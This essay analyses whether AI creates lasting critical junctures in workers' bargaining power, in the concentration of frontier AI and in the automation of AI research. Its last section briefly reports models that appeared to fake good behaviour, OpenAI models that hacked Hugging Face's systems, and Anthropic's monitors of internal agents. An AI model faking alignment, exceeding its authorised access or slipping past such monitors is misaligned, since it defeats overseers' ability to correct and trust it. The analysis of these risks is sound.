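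Oil states are only partly comparable. A Norwegian company cannot use oil to replace a nurse, so most people in Norway still have work that others need. Oil also lies under the country that taxes it, whereas Carvalho expects the largest AI profits to go to companies in the United States and China. Other countries could lose their income tax revenue without gaining much to replace it, especially if those companies book their profits in tax havens.

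Nagar and Eaves also expect countries to diverge, because AI affects industries differently, laws change slowly, access to chips and the internet is very unequal, and governments disagree about what AI is. They note that the United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are offline. In general, they expect institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated.

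That may be true of the institutions they discuss most, such as the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry and Britain's AI Security Institute. But a government can close an agency fairly easily, and they don't explain why these differences would last. They open with the plague's effect on wages but never ask how AI would affect workers' bargaining power, which is the part of that history most relevant to who holds power afterwards.

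Nagar and Eaves also conflate two causes of divergence. Unequal access to AI exposes countries to shocks of different sizes, whereas differing beliefs and laws that are slow to change affect how countries respond to the same shock. The pollen evidence from Eastern Europe raised the same problem for the Black Death. Concentration could even make countries more alike if a few companies undercut wages and drain tax revenue everywhere outside their home countries. Nagar and Eaves make a reasonable case that AI will loosen many constraints, but they do not identify a juncture in any particular institution.

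### What happened to jobs by late 2026

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, to compare occupations that AI could affect a great deal with those it could affect less. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the more exposed occupations fell about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew about 10 per cent. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent in the July 2025 data.

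The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. This resembles the early stage of what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring at the bottom before they dismiss anyone higher up.

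Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis among new graduates in the US government's household survey for June to August 2026, when graduates enter the job market. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

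Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from ADP's count of young programmers, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. Household surveys also cover far fewer people than payroll records, so they can miss a moderate change in one age group.

Newer American evidence suggests that the problem is finding work rather than keeping it. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find a new job. Goldman Sachs also found that, among people laid off since 2025, those from exposed jobs took about a month longer than others to find work, and the delay was longer for people aged 35 and over, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan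 un mes más* (2026). The bank had to guess who had lost a job to AI, using a score based on occupation, industry and whether the employer had abolished the post.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen 14 per cent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ifo Institute figures in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The same article reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs vulnerable to it, according to a Statistics Canada study described in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

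Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those using AI, 39 per cent had added staff in the past year and 11 per cent had cut staff. Where AI contributed to cuts, employers were far more likely to say early-career workers had suffered most than to say the opposite.

None of this establishes that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the occupations they compare were already diverging before ChatGPT appeared, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Companies that hired too many programmers during the pandemic might have cut back even without AI.

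Even a proven effect on young workers would be weak evidence about bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have hired fewer people rather than lowered base pay, whereas the simple model predicts lower pay for everyone. Current AI replaces some tasks and makes some experienced workers more valuable, so it is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the third. Better measures of workers' power would be whether strikes still win concessions, how much of national income goes to wages, and how much governments still rely on taxing wages.

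### Is there a decisive moment?

The fall in bargaining power itself is a poor candidate for a critical juncture. Thousands of companies would decide separately whether to hire a person or use AI, and no single decision would matter much. As with the shift to working from home, there might never be a day when anyone could have stopped it.

A decision about who receives the income from AI is a better candidate for a critical juncture, because a few people could make it on a known date. For example, a law could give the public a permanent stake in AI companies, and it could last if every citizen received a dividend and voted to protect it. An annual payment that the legislature had to renew would be much easier to end. The 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit lapsed after one year because Congress did not renew it.

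Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare, and governments to strike a deal with the AI companies to tax their profits instead. By then the companies could demand a say in how the money was spent. A government would not need their permission if it changed its taxes while most revenue still came from wages.

A change to voting power could matter more than a change to ownership or tax, since voters could revisit a bad decision about either as long as their votes counted. Norway found its first large oil field in 1969 and did not create its oil fund until 1990. The delay did little lasting harm because Norwegians kept control of their government throughout. So a country may have no urgent deadline for claiming its share of AI income if its elections are secure, but very little time if they are not.

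Workers would find it hard to tell from their wages how much time they had left to bargain. Suppose there are nine AI workers per person, land and capital are fixed, and the share of work that needs people gradually shrinks. When half of the work still needs people, wages are 65 per cent higher than before AI, and at 30 per cent they are still 26 per cent higher. At 20 per cent they are 10 per cent lower than before AI, and at 10 per cent they are 54 per cent lower. The human share of income falls at every step, from 33 per cent to 7 per cent. Voters who waited for their pay to drop before demanding a stake would already have lost most of their economic leverage.

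## The concentration of frontier AI: what keeps an arrangement in place after it is chosen

If AI takes over much of people's work, a large share of the income will go to whoever owns the best models. In 2026, a few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models. A government that wants wider or public ownership has to judge whether ownership will become less concentrated without intervention or whether the current arrangement will become harder to change every year.

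The arrangement considered here is that only a small group of companies and countries can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. One company's lead over the others is a separate arrangement, since it could begin or end without changing the group.

### Why the original cause may no longer matter

The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of an arrangement that lasted after its cause was gone. Beyer, in *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!*, retells the economic historian Paul David's account. Early typewriters jammed easily, so their designers rearranged the letters until the machines jammed less. Typists on QWERTY machines then won speed contests, mainly because they already typed with ten fingers, and early training courses taught the same layout. Later machines could not jam, but by then a great many people had learned QWERTY. The economists Stan Liebowitz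 and Stephen Margolis call this history a fable, but few people today would choose a keyboard because of how typewriters jammed.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described the general pattern in 1968:

X → Y → D → Y → D → …

The original cause produces an arrangement, which then has effects that keep it in place. The keyboard layout was adopted because typewriters jammed. People then learned the layout, which gave the next manufacturer a reason to use it too. Thelen (2013) concludes that the factors that create an institution may differ from those that sustain it.

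For frontier AI, X might include the researchers, investors and cloud-computing companies that the United States already had when language models began to work well. D would be anything concentration produces that helps it continue, such as revenue or political influence. If D is strong, removing the original advantages now would change very little.

Frontier AI could also stay concentrated without any loop, because it is so expensive to build. There would then be few builders in every period, but not necessarily the same ones. A loop gives today's builders an advantage even over a newcomer with just as much money.

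### An urn with two colours

W. Brian Arthur, who also described island drivers settling on one side of the road by chance, studied such loops with a simple model. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes a version in which an urn holds one black ball and one red one. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat until the urn is full. The colours could stand for two companies, and each draw for a customer choosing between them.

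The first draw is black half the time. The urn then holds two black balls and one red, so the chance of another black is 2/3. After two blacks it is 3/4. The chance of three blacks in a row is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

Two blacks and a red can come in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, which also adds up to 1/4. One black and two reds have the same total probability, as do three reds. Every possible number of blacks is therefore equally likely after three draws, and this holds for any number of draws. Black's share can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

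Black's share does settle, however. The first draw moves it from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point.

If popularity counts for more, so that each colour's chance is proportional to the *square* of its number of balls, the odds on black after one black draw are 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and after two they are 9 to 1. Once one colour has been drawn first, there is a 54 per cent chance that the other is never drawn. Eventually, every draw from then on is the same colour. If popularity counts for less, as when chances follow the square root, the shares drift back towards equality.

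| A colour's chance is proportional to | Chance of black when it leads 3 to 1 | Chance that the first three draws match | Black's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of its number | 63% | 37% | 50% |
| Its number | 75% | 50% | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| The square of its number | 90% | 72% | 0 or 100% |

Someone who predicts a monopoly in AI has to show that a lead brings a more than proportional advantage, not just that success makes further success more likely. If the advantage is only proportional, three or four companies could share the market indefinitely.

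The urn also shows why waiting makes an arrangement harder to change. If it holds two black balls and one red, adding one red ball restores equality, but if it holds 200 black and 100 red, the same shares, it takes 100 more red balls. Arthur likewise argued that a subsidy for a technology is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early.

### What makes an arrangement feed itself

Arthur names four sources of increasing returns, the tendency of an option to become more attractive as more people choose it. High set-up costs give people a reason to stick with one option and spread the cost over more output. Learning makes continued use cheaper or better. Coordination makes an option more useful when others have chosen it. For example, new railway lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, according to *Path Dependence*, an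 article on economic history. The fourth source is expectations, since people tend to back whatever they expect others to back.

Most of the economy does not work this way. A coffee grower who keeps expanding eventually has to plant worse land, so each extra field yields less.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that increasing returns often trap people in a bad option. If a better technology would pay off in the long run, investors have a reason to fund it through its early losses. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Both points seem to hold for frontier AI. Investors have put enormous sums into companies that hope to overtake the leader, but no investor can profit directly from a better competition law.

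Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to increasing returns. People have to act together to achieve much, so they join the party or movement they expect others to join. Laws bind everyone, including those who would rather opt out. People in office can use their authority to change the rules in their favour, and a small advantage can grow large. Politics also lacks any measure as clear as profit, so mistakes may go unnoticed for years.

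He cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century, a record few companies match.

Increasing returns explain only some kinds of persistence. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney 2000) distinguishes four reasons why people keep an institution going. The historical examples below follow Beyer's summary of the article.

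| Reason | Example | Possible equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: each person gains by keeping it | QWERTY and other technical standards | Customers stay because switching costs more than it saves |
| Functional: a larger system relies on it | European capitalism within the world economy | Banks and hospitals build their work around a few suppliers |
| Power: those who benefit can defend it | American private companies, which gained ground from state enterprises around 1830 and used their new influence to promote private business | Leading companies lobby for rules that suit them |
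| Legitimation: people think it right | English master-and-servant law, which American courts applied until the 1930s | Officials believe that only large, established companies can safely handle dangerous models |

Each mechanism of path dependence is open to change in its own way, and Beyer criticises other scholars for treating them all as equally stable. A cheaper competitor could win over customers who stay only because of switching costs, but it would not change an official's belief that small companies are unsafe. American courts dropped the old labour law only after collective agreements had made it look out of date.

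### Revenue, computing power and better models

In the feedback loop that people mention most often, a company with a good model earns revenue, buys more computing power, trains a better model and earns more. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a similar chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, which in turn affects what investors expect. He offers it as a conceptual framework and does not test it. He also stresses that a more capable model does not guarantee higher productivity, so it may not bring in more revenue either.

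Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital investment of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so the spending depends on what these companies expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now. Those expectations can keep the investment loop going for years, but they can also collapse quickly.

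The evidence that revenue protects a leader is weak. In September 2025, Frey's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* gave the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI about 70 per cent of the commercial market for large language models. Within a year, press reports put OpenAI behind Anthropic, a smaller rival. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's was probably a good deal lower at the time, since the Business Times reported in mid-August that it had passed $40 billion. In late September, however, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI near $70 billion. The two companies may not count revenue in the same way, and Frey's percentage measures something slightly different. Still, if a 70 per cent share strongly reinforced itself, it should have been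 much harder to lose.

More computing power does not reliably produce the best model either. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research organisation Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. xAI owns it, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than xAI's. The comparison is rough because one data centre is only part of the computing power a company can use.

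The market for AI chips looks more like the urn with strong reinforcement. Frey put Nvidia's share of the specialised processors that train these models at about 92 per cent in 2025. Programmers have spent years learning Nvidia's software and writing code for it, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose Nvidia.

A company might also use its best model to do some of the research for the next one. This loop could be stronger than the others, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gets help that no competitor can buy. How strong the loop is depends on how much AI research the models can do.

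### Customers who find it hard to leave

Switching costs can make the market less open than it appears. Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, measures how open a market is by tracing where use actually goes:

openness = 1 − Σ (share of use × how closed that channel is)

Channels include cloud services, models and data formats. Each channel gets a score from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), and these scores are summed across all channels.

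In a hypothetical market, half of all use goes through a channel with a closedness score of 0.8 and half through one with a score of 0.2. Openness is 1 − (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.5. If the supplier of the more closed channel then makes moving data elsewhere so awkward that its share of use rises to 80 per cent, openness falls to 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32, although neither channel has become more closed. An analyst who kept the old shares would still report 0.5.

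Bellanca applies the same measure to countries that rely on foreign computing power. If 60 per cent of a country's use runs on foreign systems that score at least 0.7, and its laws cannot lower that score, the country's openness cannot exceed 0.58, even if its domestic market is fully open. A country can therefore have very little control over its suppliers even when it has several to choose from.

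His paper is theoretical, so it does not show how high switching costs in AI are. OpenAI's apparent loss of market share suggests that they were modest for many customers in 2025 and 2026. They could rise once companies rebuild their daily work around one supplier's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A firm that uses a model to draft letters can change supplier in an afternoon, but the change could take months if the model also runs its payroll and holds years of its records.

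### Governments as customers and protectors

The leading companies could use their political influence for the same ends even while they compete for customers. Frey warns that incumbents lobby for rules, such as licensing requirements, that make it harder for newcomers to compete. Many of these rules can arise without bad intent. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it. The law might still be worth having, and legislators could exempt small companies, but large companies have little reason to ask for that exemption.

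Governments can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. A government whose army or tax office runs on one supplier's models will hesitate to break up that supplier. Pierson's point about authority applies here, since companies that help write the rules can use them to strengthen their position before the next round of rule-making.

National rivalry adds to this. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. The controls could reinforce themselves if they keep American companies ahead and that lead persuades officials that protecting it is a matter of national security. These officials would have a reason to renew the controls and to oppose an antitrust case that might slow an American company down.

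The controls seem to have had some effect. The United States and China together have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Nagar and Eaves, but the American share is much larger. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $108 billion, assuming no sales to Chinese data centres, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. American rules are only part of the explanation, because Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips.

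Export controls can also weaken the American advantage they are meant to protect. Mahoney distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones, in which an early event provokes a backlash that may transform or reverse it. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot easily buy from Nvidia. If that guaranteed demand helps the chipmakers catch up, the American advantage will end sooner.

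### A short lead and a lasting group

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that combines the results of many tests. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear lead with 58.

OpenAI's position looks stronger over a longer period. Its models held the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in March 2023, December 2024, August 2025 and September 2026. These dates do not show who led in between, but they show that OpenAI has stayed at or near the front for three and a half years. Anthropic and Google have also remained among the leaders for most of that time.

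Increasing returns can produce both patterns if they benefit the group more than any one member. Pierson notes that one company's use of an idea does not stop another from using it, and that many of the gains from increasing returns go to neighbouring firms. Silicon Valley attracts engineers, suppliers and specialised lawyers, who make it more attractive to the next company. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic takes much of what she has learned with her but stays in California, so the region keeps the advantage that OpenAI loses.

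High costs explain the rest. They exclude most of the world without favouring any particular member of the group. On this explanation, a company needs a great deal of money and access to skilled people to join, but it doesn't need to join early.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer one way to measure the group's lead. Xiaomi, better known for phones, says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of the next two open models in its comparison, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). All three were within ten points of the best closed models in early September, though Claude Opus 5.5 then widened the gap to nearly twelve. All three are also Chinese. So it seems fairly easy for other companies to get close to the leading ones, but the two countries have kept their lead.

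How much a short lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. Frequent changes in which company leads are reassuring if each lead brings only a few good months of sales, but not if a company could use a three-week lead to do something that nobody could later undo.

### What breaks a loop

Antitrust law can stop an arrangement from producing the advantages that keep it in place. Frey argues that American authorities did this by pressing IBM to sell its software separately from its computers and by breaking up the telephone company AT&T. Other firms could then sell programs to IBM's customers or build services on the telephone network. He credits this openness with much of the later growth of the software industry and the internet.

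His evidence that concentration is already holding AI back is out of date. He noted that large language models scored only about 5 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC, even after a 10,000-fold increase in scale. By 2026 the best models scored about 98 per cent on the original version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. AI might have progressed even faster in a more open market, but nobody can tell from the test scores. His history of IBM and AT&T does not depend on these scores.

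**New entrants** have a harder time when reinforcement is strong. If an urn holds one red ball and 100 black ones, red has about a 1 per cent chance of winning the next draw under the proportional rule and about 0.01 per cent under the squared rule. With 50 red balls, the chances are 33 and 20 per cent respectively. A rich newcomer can therefore overcome even strong reinforcement, as xAI largely did. Beyer adds that Arthur's model leaves out the value some customers place on being different, which he thinks helped Apple survive against a much more common standard.

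Falling costs would matter most if expense is the real barrier. They let more companies reach a given level of ability, but they also let the leaders use the savings to train something better. Each year, more companies may be able to match the previous year's best model without any increase in the number that can build the current best.

**Shocks** can weaken or strengthen the concentration of frontier AI. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would cut off nearly everyone's supply at once. A loss of confidence among investors would hurt companies that depend on borrowed money, but Alphabet and Microsoft could rely on profits from their other businesses and buy the failed companies' computers at a discount. Such a crash might leave the industry more concentrated than before.

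Removing an old loop may not produce a new stable arrangement. Some junctures lead to a long series of short-lived arrangements, which Michael Bernhard calls chronic instability in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015). His case is Germany, which went from empire to republic to dictatorship to foreign occupation between 1918 and the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949. He attributes the instability to outside shocks, changes in who the main actors are, and a mismatch between how change happens and what would hold its result in place.

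In frontier AI, a law that limits a company's market share, or a partnership that gives one government access to one company's models, may take years to put in place, while the ranking of the companies can change in three weeks. Arrangements that depend on a particular company's lead may fail one after another, as Germany's constitutions did, unless the lead becomes more durable.

### Did anyone choose this?

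Much of the concentration came about through thousands of separate decisions, as the shift to working from home did, without any vote on whether a handful of companies should build frontier AI.

The export controls of 2022 are a better candidate for a critical juncture. A small number of officials made the decision on a known date, and they could have chosen narrower rules or none. The controls affected how computing power is divided between the two countries, and that division has so far lasted longer than any company's lead.

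The argument is weakest in explaining what has kept the chip controls in force. If officials renew the controls because of the lead they protect, the decision to impose them started a self-reinforcing process. But the rivalry between the two governments began before 2022 and gives each new administration a reason to restrict chips. If that rivalry explains the renewals, the controls would probably have come within a few years anyway, and they may last only as long as the rivalry does.

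## The automation of AI research: choices made before AI systems build their successors

If AI takes over AI research, a company's short lead could become a lasting one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

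In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to affect much more than competition between companies. They argue that people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years, and that some of the best opportunities to influence the outcome would close early in that period.

The unit of analysis here is the set of rules under which AI systems build their successors. The permissive condition is AI that is good enough at research for a developer to rely on it, since developers can't hand research over to AI before then. The productive condition would be what developers and governments decide about its use.

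### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the number of people doing research, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. In their model, technology then improves by 1.25 per cent a year. To improve ten times as fast, the world would at once need 21.5 times as many researchers, because larger numbers duplicate more of one another's work. Their number would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Over ten years that comes to

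21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

times today's research effort. The human population cannot supply that many researchers, but AI might. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort first matches that of human researchers and then grows fivefold every year, or almost ten million-fold in a decade.

The model assumes that thinking can replace experiments, but many drug trials would take years however clever the researchers were. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so great advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones in medicine. Even if they are right, the calculation is better evidence about the speed of research than about how many lasting choices it would bring, because one new weapon could force governments to make more irreversible decisions than a century's worth of new theorems.

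Human deliberation would not speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course.

### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on the automation of its R&D. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

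Anthropic's model Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution. The index measures how people and AI divide the work, which may differ a good deal from how much each contributes to a better model.

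A modest improvement in Claude could have produced the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months if many tasks were just short of AL4 in February.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's July announcement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They think AI companies probably still spend less on running AI for research than on staff and experiments.

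METR, a research organisation outside the AI companies, tests models to estimate their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Charles Foster of METR said there was a "big gap" between a benchmark of self-contained, easily checked problems and real AI research.

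Researchers have to decide what to try next, and AI seems to be getting better at that too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

### Would progress speed itself up?

People use "recursive self-improvement" both for any process in which AI helps produce better AI and for AI that builds its successors alone. Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

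Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or roughly 0.15. This means one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent required.

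Suppose a developer makes its algorithms twice as efficient, so that it can train an equally good model with half the computing power. If it kept using the original amount of computing power, its model would score about 4.5 points higher. Each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, which compounds to 47 per cent. But the next improvements are harder to find, so the developer would need 100 per cent more effort to keep up the same pace. It would have to get the rest by hiring people and buying computers.

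Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but the estimate is fragile. They think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, but they also expect recent points to be worth more than the 9 per cent average. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would be worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each would be worth 9 per cent on the same assumption. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

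Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model takes two steps costing $50 million each, and AI cuts the cost of the second to $1 million. The total falls from $100 million to $51 million, but making the second step free would then save only another $1 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress "more linear than exponential".

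A critical juncture could occur even without runaway progress. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more while people still choose the direction. Those 100 people would have great influence over AI research.

### What developers have to decide

Developers choose how much research AI does and how soon. A developer can let AI run more experiments this year and fewer next year, as long as it still employs people who understand them. If it has let its researchers go, it may be unable to take the work back, because the AI may have invented methods that none of the remaining staff have studied. Researchers also have influence over developers while developers still need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies that cross certain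 lines. They add that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI does their jobs.

Developers must also decide whose instructions the systems follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI whose developers told it to obey both the US Constitution and the President. What should it do if the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure must it be before refusing? Whoever controls the most capable systems could use them to keep that control, so this choice could become very hard to reverse.

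An agreement to share control is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will have it. Suppose two countries are racing to build the most advanced AI, one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and each values resources by their square root, so extra resources matter less to a country that already has plenty. The weaker country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything, worth √0.2, or 0.45, to a 20 per cent chance of everything, worth only 0.2. The stronger country would also prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent, worth 0.89, to an 80 per cent chance of everything, worth 0.8. Once the stronger country has won, however, sharing would reduce the value of what it holds from 1 to 0.89 and gain it nothing, so the agreement would also need some means of holding the winner to it.

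The values that developers train into a system could reach later systems in two ways, the simpler of which is copying. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that saves a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. The copies would have the same values but also the same abilities, so a regime whose rivals were improving would eventually need a new model.

The other way is through training. A developer trains a model to follow a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. If that model then writes practice examples for its successor and grades the successor's answers, it can pass on habits that nobody put in the specification. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says AI is plausibly already creating or selecting training data for later models.

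Training does not copy values perfectly. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular value, the chance that it survived 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Handing research to AI could therefore cause values to drift rather than fix them in place. People could correct a bad value or restore a good one if they noticed the change, but that becomes harder if an older model with the same fault does the checking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour because of longer-term goals. Such a model could make a failed correction look successful.

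Whether anyone notices a problem in AI systems depends on who may inspect them. Inspection is also the main protection against a loyalty that somebody has secretly trained into them. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person.

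Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. This would be an improvement, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Keeping outsiders out may do more lasting damage, because nobody can later examine records the company did not keep, or easily trace a fault back through several generations of models.

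### Is there a single moment to choose?

The growth of automation is a poor candidate for a critical juncture. Employees at AI companies decide many times a day whether to give a task to a model, and hardly any of those decisions matter by themselves. Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of major changes rather than a single big step. If AI took over research between 2025 and 2035, and the resulting rules lasted only until 2045, the temporal leverage would be 1 and Capoccia and Kelemen's score would be zero.

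Competition also leaves each developer little choice about whether to automate. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard based on human votes. Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer the first company's answers to the fourth's only about 53 per cent of the time. If any one of the four had stopped using AI for research, the other three could probably have continued without that company. A short delay is possible, since OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public argument about slowing down is partly about whether developers would accept a long delay.

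Two models can perform equally well and still follow different rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to favour honest and reliable models, and if they are right, most developers will train for those qualities anyway. Very few customers, though, will choose a model for what it would do if a president ordered it to break the law. The people who write a model's specification are much freer to choose its rules on questions like that, and their choices may also influence other companies' models if everyone copies their specification.

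Like Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, specifications and access rules also come from identifiable people who could have written something else. They are the most plausible candidates for a critical juncture in the automation of AI research.

However, a company's specification settles little if the company can rewrite it a month later. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition requires people's choices to matter less after the juncture than during it. That would happen if people could no longer tell whether a change to a model had worked, or if those in control of the systems could block any change. Neither seems to be true yet at Anthropic, where people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. The juncture may therefore have begun, but nobody has shown that people's choices will matter less after it.

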